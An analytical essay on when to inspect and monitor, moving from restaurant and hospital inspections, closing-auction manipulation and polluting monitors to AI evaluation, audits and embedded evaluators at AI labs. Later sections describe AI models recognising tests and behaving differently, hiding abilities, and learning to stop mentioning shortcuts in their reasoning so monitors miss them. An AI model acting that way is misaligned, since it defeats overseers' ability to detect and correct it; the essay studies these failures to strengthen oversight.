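Suppose a restaurant saves £20 on each day it doesn't clean its kitchen, and loses £1,000 if an inspector finds the kitchen dirty. If the inspector comes on the first of every month, the restaurant cleans once a month. If the inspector has a one in 30 chance of coming on any given day, a dirty kitchen costs an average of £33 a day in penalties, so the restaurant cleans every day. The inspector makes about the same number of visits either way.

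Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a version in which quality changes more slowly. A firm's effort affects the chance that its quality improves or declines, and its profits depend on its reputation. Each inspection reveals the firm's current quality to the public. If the regulator wants only to make the firm work hard, the cheapest policy is to keep the chance of an inspection constant, however recent the last one was, so that the firm never has a period when it can safely relax.

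A regulator may also want the information for its own sake, for example to find a fault before it causes an accident. Random visits then waste money because some fall close together, and an inspection the day after another reveals almost nothing new. Fixed intervals are best if information is the main aim and the firm needs little encouragement. Varas and colleagues give the example of American aircraft, which undergo one type of check every 400 to 600 flight hours.

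When both aims matter, the best policy is a mixture. Each firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length after an inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool, from which it draws firms at a constant rate.

Random inspections can also be too rare to deter anyone. Varas and colleagues cite an earlier result by the economist Edward Lazear that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive. If the restaurant's inspector can afford only two visits a year, a dirty kitchen costs an average of about £5.50 a day in penalties, and the restaurant never cleans. If the inspector announces that both visits will fall in January or February, without giving the dates, the average cost of a dirty kitchen rises to about £34 a day during those two months, and the restaurant keeps the kitchen clean for that period.

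The best timing also depends on the task. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) cites a finding that random inspections give better incentives for preventing a breakdown, and periodic ones for achieving a breakthrough. A bank that neglects its risk controls may collapse before a scheduled inspection, so the inspection isn't much of a threat, whereas a random inspector might come tomorrow. An entrepreneur who neglects an invention delays success and will probably still be working on it at the scheduled review. Keeping an AI model's safeguards running is more like the bank's task.

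Achim and Knoepfle's own model gives a reason to prefer predictable checks. An inspector who expects a firm to comply has little reason to pay for a visit just to confirm it. If the timetable is public, the firm notices a missed visit, concludes that the inspector has stopped paying attention, and stops complying. The inspector therefore keeps to the timetable. With random dates, the firm can't tell whether the inspector skipped a visit or had none scheduled, so the inspector can save money by skipping visits. Random inspections are cheaper only if the inspector can credibly promise to carry them out.

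Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or keeping records that the public can verify. An agency could also give an auditor a sealed list of the dates to open at the end of the year.

Regulators face pressure to save money on oversight. Achim and Knoepfle point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. To save money, the US aviation regulator had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own planes, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Quietly dropping a few random visits would have been easier than this retreat, which everyone could see.

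### Auctions that end at a random moment

Many stock exchanges set the closing price in an auction. They collect orders for several minutes, then carry out as many as possible at a single price. If everyone knows when the auction ends, a manipulator can place a large order at the last second and leave nobody time to respond.

This appears to have happened in Hong Kong, where the exchange introduced a ten-minute closing auction in May 2008. On 9 March 2009, two seconds before the deadline, someone placed an order to sell more than 4.7 million HSBC shares. The price fell from HK$37 to HK$33, and the next morning it opened at HK$37.25. *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions* (Suen and Wan, 2010) studied 39 of Hong Kong's largest companies and found unusually large orders and price changes in the last five seconds of the auctions. These were more common on days when certain derivatives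 tied to the closing price expired, and prices tended to reverse afterwards. So even very heavily traded shares are vulnerable if the auction is badly designed, as Hong Kong's was in accepting orders at anything from a ninth of the 4pm price to nine times that price.

The exchange abandoned the auction two weeks after the HSBC incident and went back to using the median of five prices from the last minute of trading. Suen and Wan call this a "random closing procedure", although the exchange took the prices at fixed times.

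*Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) models a trader who wants to move an auction price, and finds that this trader always waits until the last moment. To counter this, it proposes a random closing time and fees that change during the auction. The model covers a single auction and assumes that nobody else behaves strategically.

A random ending helps mainly by giving other traders time to respond to a manipulator's order. Unlike a push on one of five closes, which may never matter, an order placed early in an auction still counts when the auction ends, but the manipulator loses the advantage of surprise. Suppose an auction is equally likely to end at any point in a two-minute period. An order placed two seconds before the end of that period has less than a 2% chance of being in time. An order placed at the beginning always counts, but other traders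 have an average of a minute to notice the price move and trade against it.

Hong Kong reintroduced its closing auction in 2016 with an end time chosen at random between 4:08pm and 4:10pm, according to the South China Morning Post's *Five things to know about Hong Kong stock market’s new closing auction*. Markets Media reported that London and Australia already had similar arrangements. On Euronext, which runs several European exchanges, the random period lasts only 30 seconds (*Effects of MiFID II on stock price formation* (2020)).

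*Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations* found that Hong Kong's new auction reduced manipulation more than the old one had. But the redesign introduced price limits as well as randomized timing, so the improvement can't be attributed to randomness alone.

Studies of several markets give a better idea of the separate effect of random endings. Lin, Michayluk and Zou (2023), in *Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?*, examined three markets that adopted them. Sudden price jumps at the end of auctions became less likely, and on the one exchange with detailed order data, traders changed the timing of their orders and cancellations.

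*How should we ring the closing bell?* (Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 exchanges before and after they changed how they set closing prices. It estimated the probability of manipulation with an index that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš derived from prosecuted cases. The table shows the estimated change in that probability, in percentage points. "Price controls" are limits on the closing price, or rules that extend the auction if the price moves too far.

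| | All markets | Developed markets, heavily traded shares | Developed markets, thinly traded shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing a basic auction | −8.2 | +15.5 | +11.9 |
| Adding a random ending | +0.3 | −7.4 | −5.7 |
| Adding price controls | −9.0 | −19.6 | −11.0 |

Across all markets, a random ending had no detectable effect. It helped in developed markets, though less than price controls did, and appeared to make manipulation worse in emerging ones. Dyhrberg and colleagues suggest that emerging markets may have too little trading to benefit. This fits the explanation above, since extra time to respond helps only if there are traders to use it. The estimates are uncertain because exchanges choose their own rules and often adopt several at once.

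Manipulators can also move to another target. Alexakis, Pappas and Skarmeas (2021), in *Market abuse under different close price determination mechanisms*, studied the Athens exchange using records that identified individual investors. They found that manipulation of the closing price fell but did not stop after the exchange introduced a closing auction in 2005. Some of it shifted to the reference price, which the exchange takes just before the auction.

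### Surprise visits to hospitals

Restaurants and hospitals provide evidence from outside finance. Varas and colleagues cite Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's finding that random inspections improved restaurant hygiene.

Hospital inspections show a limit of surprise. Accreditation visits to American hospitals are unannounced but last several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), by Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena, compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Of those admitted during the visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others.

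The difference is small, and the study couldn't establish what staff did differently. But the hospitals had little or no warning, and mortality was lower only during the visits. Surprise prevents preparation, but people can still behave differently once the inspectors arrive. An AI model that recognises a test can also change its behaviour.

### Hidden test questions

An evaluator can keep a test's content secret even if everyone knows its date. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses when this secrecy encourages an AI developer to improve its model broadly.

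A model's developer wants a high score but can't improve everything at once. Suppose it divides its effort among ten languages, and the model's score in each is 100 times the square root of that language's share of the effort. If the evaluator publishes a test of English and Chinese, the developer puts half its effort into each. The model scores 71 in both and zero in the other eight, an average of 14 across all ten. If the developer thinks any of the ten could be tested, it spreads its effort evenly, and the model scores about 32 in every language.

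The evaluator may have tests in only two of the ten languages, English and Chinese, as long as the developer doesn't know that. An evaluator can therefore encourage work on abilities it can't measure by revealing less about which ones it tests.

Truong and colleagues prove that no published, fixed test can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out any relevant task. An omitted task may matter enough that the developer should work on it, but the test gives the developer no reason to. If the tasks are instead drawn at random and kept hidden, the developer does best by preparing for each task according to how likely it thinks that task is to appear. The result is ideal if those beliefs match how much each task matters to society, and gets worse as they diverge.

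As with closing prices, a single random draw gives a noisy result. Drawing more tasks makes the score more accurate, but it also exposes more of the evaluator's tasks to the developer.

Truong and colleagues put an upper limit on the damage from this leakage. They assume that the developer knows all F relevant tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about how much each matters. After it has seen m tasks in earlier rounds, the loss in the model's average performance is at most

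4Bm/(m + F),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The table assumes scores between 0 and 1, so B is 1, and a total of 400 tasks, with ten revealed in each round.

| Rounds completed | Tasks revealed, m | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 140 | 1.04 |

When scores range from 0 to 1, no model can do worse than another by more than 1, so the last row gives no information. The limit reaches B when 4m = m + F, so it stops being informative once the evaluator has revealed a third of the tasks. That takes 14 rounds at ten tasks a round, but only four at 40. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a third as the point at which a test stops working.

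The remedy is to keep adding tasks that the test has neglected, identified through reports of failures in real use or reviews of what the test covers. In simulations based on an existing test of knowledge and reasoning, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated the tasks, but rose and then fell if the evaluator did. The loss was greatest when the evaluator published everything and updated rarely, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default. HELM, a well-known collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

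This model fits tests of safeguards well. A developer that doesn't know which dangerous requests the testers will try has to make its filters work on all of them. The model fits tests of dangerous abilities less well, because the developer usually wants a low score. Secret questions would still prevent the developer from training an AI model to fail only on the published ones.

Secrecy works only if someone other than the developer chooses the questions and runs the test. It also makes the evaluator's work harder for outsiders to check. New questions don't help if the model can detect that they are all tests.

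### Auditing past decisions

A developer can put too little effort into every test of its models, so an unexpected test date achieves little. An overseer can instead thoroughly check a random sample of the developer's past decisions.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) argues for such audits in ordinary product development. Companies increasingly use automated tests to decide whether to change an AI product. They ship changes that score very well, drop those that score badly, and try those with unclear results on some of their users. In one of Schultzberg's examples, 14% of changes ship and 6% are dropped, all without a user trial.

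The company then learns nothing about how users would have responded to those 20%. If high scores for a customer support system no longer indicate that it solves customers' problems, the remaining trials may still look normal. Schultzberg proposes running trials on a random share of the changes that would otherwise have shipped immediately, but he leaves open how large that share should be.

A safety audit would need a different check, because a trial on users might never reveal that a model can help build a weapon. Auditors could repeat the developer's tests with several times the effort, or compare the developer's predictions with what happened after release. Because the sample would be random, the audits would also help show how common distorted results are.

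Whether audits deter a developer depends on the penalty. Suppose weak testing gets a model to market earlier and earns the developer an extra $10 million. An auditor examines one release in ten and detects weak testing in half of the cases it examines. The developer then has a 5% chance of being caught, so only a penalty above $200 million makes weak testing unprofitable. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to the developer's reputation or restrictions on selling the model.

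AI companies also make few major releases. If a company releases a model every two months and auditors randomly examine one release in ten, there is a 53% chance that they examine none in a given year. Even if 20 random audits found no serious errors, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Auditors would do better to examine every major release and save random selection for more numerous items, such as individual test results, minor updates and internal uses of a model.

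### The developer chooses the release date

A fund manager can't move the end of the quarter, but an AI developer usually decides when to submit a model for testing and when to release it. The developer can prepare for as long as it likes and wait until the results look good. Evaluators therefore can't make the pre-release test a surprise, and any surprise tests have to take place earlier in development or after release.

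During development, a company could save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of each one, which would reveal any later change. Evaluators would then choose at random which copies to test. A company that wanted to hide an ability would have to hide it in every copy, not only the one it submitted for release.

After release, evaluators could check on random dates whether customers are getting the version and safeguards that passed the test. They would have to use ordinary customer accounts, because a developer that recognises the testers can turn a safeguard on just for them. Random sampling would also help find accidental gaps, such as the failure of Anthropic's filters to catch the contractors' conversations for almost a year. If those conversations made up 1% of the total, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including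 at least one.

Checks after release are less useful when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company can be penalized but can't recall the copies others have downloaded. Random checks of such a model have to take place during development.

Surprise checks are well suited to models that a company uses only internally, because the company often has no launch date to prepare for. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months. These resemble the periodic reviews that Varas and colleagues model, and random checks between reports would give the company less opportunity to relax.

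But evaluators can't run a surprise test if they need the developer's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so developers could refuse a surprise test or delay it until they were ready. Even an evaluator with that power would give the developer weeks of warning if it had to negotiate secure access and learn the company's systems each time. A surprise test of an internal model is practical only if the evaluators already have working access or are inside the company.

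## Continuous monitoring

Evaluators who already work inside a company can watch all the time, so they don't have to choose when to measure. Monitoring is continuous if it has no planned gaps and its findings can change the decision at any time.

Many systems that look continuous meet only the first condition. Some American air monitors run every day, but the EPA still classifies counties once a year, using three-year averages of the readings. If a county's air gets worse in February, the readings rise that month but the county's legal status stays the same.

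The power to act at any time matters because it determines how long a distortion has to last. Suppose the seller from the earlier example, whose harmful product earns 1 a month for ten months, can hide the harm at a cost of k a month. With a single final test, the seller hides the harm for one month and earns 10, so hiding it pays if k is below 10. If an overseer watches throughout and can withdraw the product immediately, the seller has to spend k every month to earn that month's 1, so hiding the harm pays only if k is below 1.

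Now suppose the overseer gets monthly reports but makes no decision until the tenth month is over. The seller earns the full 10 without hiding anything, so it has a reason to distort the reports only if the decision affects what it can sell afterwards.

Continuous monitoring doesn't help much when k is close to zero, as it is for false LIBOR estimates and weak testing of AI models.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

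A monitor meant to run continuously can still have unplanned gaps. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge for five days. They did it for political revenge but called it a traffic study. An air monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City recorded none of the pollution from the traffic jam because it had stopped three days before the closure. It stayed off for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

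Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, asked whether this monitor tended to stop at convenient times. Local agencies' public alerts about bad air show when officials expected a high reading. Jersey City had 21 episodes of alerts between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. This fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by almost 29 points on the alert day and the day before. Mu and colleagues assigned the 21 episodes to random dates 5,000 times, and only 1.4% of these schedules produced such a large change.

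They ran the same test on 1,359 monitors with daily schedules. About 159 showed a change around alerts that was significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 68, so many of the 159 are probably false positives. The excess came from monitors that lost data around alerts, not from monitors that gained it. The suspicious monitors were concentrated in certain places. The Phoenix area had 23 among its 86 monitors, while Chicago and Philadelphia had very few despite having many monitors. A monitor was 6.6 percentage points more likely to be suspicious if its county was failing a federal limit.

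The EPA's rules make such gaps worthwhile. A monitor typically has to collect only 75% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates the average. Zou pointed out in an interview with Resources that this amounts to assuming the air on those days was average. Suppose the air contains 14 micrograms of particles per cubic metre on 80 days of a quarter and 28 on the other ten. The true average is 15.6, above the annual limit of 15 at the time. If the monitor is off on the ten bad days, the recorded average is 14, and the monitor has still collected 89% of its readings.

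EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the bad air. Mu and colleagues replied that the monitors then missed the peaks they were being prepared for. Maintenance also doesn't easily explain why the pattern was more common in counties failing a limit. Whatever the motive, the readings understate the pollution. Using data from nearby monitors, Mu and colleagues estimated that particle levels at the suspicious monitors were above 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days they could check.

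Shutdowns like these may also explain part of the EPA Inspector General's later finding that the air was dirtier when daily monitors were off.

### Making a missing reading expensive

The EPA treats missing data much more harshly in its Acid Rain Program, which requires power plants to hold a tradeable permit for the sulphur dioxide they emit. Sensors in the smokestacks record emissions in real time. If a plant captures less than 90% of its hourly data, the EPA can fill the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours.

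Suppose a plant normally emits one ton an hour and emitted three tons in its worst recent hour. Ten hours of missing data then count as 30 tons instead of about ten, and the plant needs permits for all 30. Mu and colleagues cite research that credits this approach with the program's near-perfect compliance record.

The rule doesn't remove every incentive to lose data. A plant that expects to emit five tons in the next hour would still gain by losing that reading, because the missing hour would count as three tons. The rule can also penalize a plant for an accidental breakdown, although the 90% threshold allows for some downtime.

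The 35-day US government shutdown of 2018–19 kept EPA inspectors at home and disrupted the manual collection of particle samples, but smokestack sensors for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides kept transmitting. Resources' *Pumping Up Pollution during Government Shutdowns with Neha Khanna and Ruohao Zhang* reports that satellite readings of particles near coal plants rose by 15–20%, then quickly fell back when the inspectors returned. The two gases didn't increase. Khanna and Zhang, two of the researchers who compared the pollutants, suspect that plants saved money by turning down the equipment that removes particles from their exhaust.

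Continuous measurement may explain only part of the difference, because plants also need permits for the gases. Particle levels barely changed near plants in counties that were already failing federal limits, perhaps because state and local inspectors there kept working and filled the gap in oversight.

Continuous monitoring can still leave some areas unmonitored. When China automated its air monitors, the readings became harder to falsify, but officials could still clean the air around the instruments. After the change, cities with a history of manipulating data had larger differences in pollution between monitored and unmonitored areas, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). Humidity near the monitors also rose, which would make sense if officials were spraying water there to settle the dust.

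### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

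Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Other industries have long had resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and a banking regulator keeps staff at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Meat companies may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, which gives them a strong reason to avoid gaps in inspection.

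METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, which had exposed weaknesses there too. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could clarify questions and fill gaps in the evidence.

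In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic has since started to carry out its commitment. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. When Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in the November assessment of its research speed, METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

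OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models undermine their own safeguards during training, testing and internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.

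Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each group access to some internal resources, depending on what its assessment needs, but less access than an employee has.

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to having no planned gaps, since Apollo's work at OpenAI has an end date. But the evaluators' main power at both companies is to report what they find, which is much weaker than a meat inspector's power. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Apollo Research similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in real decisions.

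Charnock and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which a named senior employee would have to respond to the evaluators' findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board. Eventually, the worst cases would go to a government body if the board failed to act. Only a government could give evaluators a power that the company can't take back.

### If evaluators can't stay

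Charnock and colleagues think AI is changing fast enough to justify a permanent presence. They also compare four ways to time shorter reviews where a permanent presence isn't yet possible.

| Review | When it happens | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | When the developer agrees to one | Easy to arrange, so useful for a first trial | The developer can wait until it expects a good result |
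| Periodic | On a fixed schedule, such as every three months | Evaluators can compare results and check repairs | The developer has time to prepare |
| Event-based | After an agreed trigger, such as a large rise in ability or a serious incident | Scarce evaluators go where risks have changed | Evaluators often rely on the developer to report the trigger |
| Unannounced | On a date the evaluator chooses | Evaluators are more likely to see normal conditions | Access at short notice is expensive, and developers may refuse |

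Ad hoc reviews are the most vulnerable to the problem with snapshots, because the party under review helps choose when they happen. Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic reviews as a baseline, with extra ones after important events. Each type partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, since a periodic review can reveal that the developer failed to report an event that should have triggered an extra one.

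### Staff, secrets and friendships

A permanent presence takes a lot of people. If each of the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by early 2026 hosted six evaluators, as Anthropic does, they would need 72. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect some to move staff away from pre-release testing. The host also has to provide engineers, security staff and lawyers.

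Evaluators inside a company will also learn its secrets, sometimes by overhearing a conversation. The company can give them company laptops, check what they take out of the building, and bar them from joining a competitor for a while. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing, which may expose sensitive systems over the internet.

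Secrecy rules can also weaken the evaluators' reports. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers still won't know what was left out.

Evaluators may also grow too close to their hosts. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR staff would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if they were held to accountants' standards. METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which is some evidence against this worry, but sharing an office for years could make such disagreement harder.

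Money can create similar ties. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like contract work.

Evaluation organisations can rotate their staff, but each newcomer then has to learn the company's systems. They can also keep experienced staff in place and have their findings reviewed by colleagues who work elsewhere and are less close to the company.

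### A monitor that affects training

Monitoring real use avoids one weakness of testing, because nobody has to make a test look real. In the earlier example, a model misbehaved in 2% of tests but in 8% of real conversations. A monitor that read the real conversations would find the 8%, if it could recognise the misbehaviour. Many monitors look for it in the model's written reasoning, which works only while the model writes down what it is doing.

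Training can undermine this. Charnock and colleagues warn that a configuration error can make a model's rewards depend on what it writes in its reasoning, which encourages the model to be less open. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions it in 30 of those 40. The developer wants to discourage shortcuts but accidentally penalises the model for mentioning them. By the end of training, the model takes a shortcut in 35 of 100 tasks and mentions it in only 10 of those 35.

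Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would see a fall of two-thirds, but the true number fell by only an eighth because unmentioned shortcuts rose from ten to 25. The model can avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not mentioning it, and training rewards both.

Continuous monitoring removes the reason to concentrate distortion at one moment, but if the monitor's findings feed back into training, they can produce distortion throughout the run. The penalty can push the model towards silence at any point, so checking more often would not help.

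This complicates the power to act on findings. Halting a release because of a finding doesn't teach the model to hide anything, but training the model on the finding might. Even without a penalty, a company that keeps trying new versions until the monitor stops raising alarms will favour versions that the monitor can't catch. Suppose 80 of 100 versions misbehave and the monitor catches 90% of those. If it raises no false alarms, it passes all 20 good versions and eight bad ones, so 29% of the versions that pass are bad.

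A company can reduce this problem by having at least one monitor that it never uses to train or select models. Embedded evaluators could run it and report only serious findings. They could also examine copies of the model saved during training. Charnock and colleagues point out that signs of misbehaviour can increase during training and then disappear, so a test of the finished model may miss them.

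### Published weights and staged release

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the model continuously. It can't see what happens on other people's computers, and it can't withdraw their copies. Reports of misuse may still reach the company, but they mostly help with decisions about the next model.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also learn from users. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) discusses the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update. Social media worked well for reporting this fault because it affected many people and made for entertaining posts. To find less obvious faults, Dai and colleagues propose that users send reports about a specific system to an organisation that looks for patterns, as US health agencies do with reports of vaccine side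 effects. People who misuse a model won't report their own misuse, so user reports can only supplement other monitoring.

Even in medicine, few AI developers plan for monitoring after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have such a plan.

Staged release means giving a model to more people, or giving them more control over it, in steps. A company might first offer the model to a few customers on its own servers, then to all of them, and publish the weights last. Until it publishes the weights, it can reverse each step by withdrawing access, although it can't undo harm already done.

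The earlier example of an overseer approving a product shows the value of continuous monitoring. Suppose a safe model brings a benefit of 1 a month for ten months, and a harmful one does damage of 4 a month. The model has a 30% chance of being harmful, and the overseer can find out only through a month of real use.

| Plan | Result if safe | Result if harmful | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights immediately | 10 | −40 | −5 |
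| Offer it to all customers for a month, then publish if safe | 10 | −4 | 5.8 |
| Offer it to a tenth of customers for a month, then publish if safe | 9.1 | −0.4 | 6.25 |

Publishing the model immediately is worse than never releasing it, which would score zero. Either trial makes release worthwhile, because the company can still stop if the model proves harmful. At this level of risk, the smaller trial is better if it reveals as much as the larger one. It may not, because a rare fault is easy to miss with only a few customers.

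The result also depends heavily on the monitor. If it misses one harmful model in five, the average for the smaller trial drops from 6.25 to 4.09. Almost all of the extra damage occurs after publication, when nobody can stop it. A company that doesn't trust its monitor can extend the trial or keep the model on its own servers permanently.

Someone may still want to distort the decision at each stage. Dividing the gain from a release into smaller steps reduces the incentive at each one. In the fixed-prize model, when the prize is a quarter as large, the largest shortfall worth closing through distortion is half as large. But this works only if every step requires new evidence. If a good result in the first trial leads automatically to publication, the developer has as much to gain from distorting that trial as it had from distorting a single release test.
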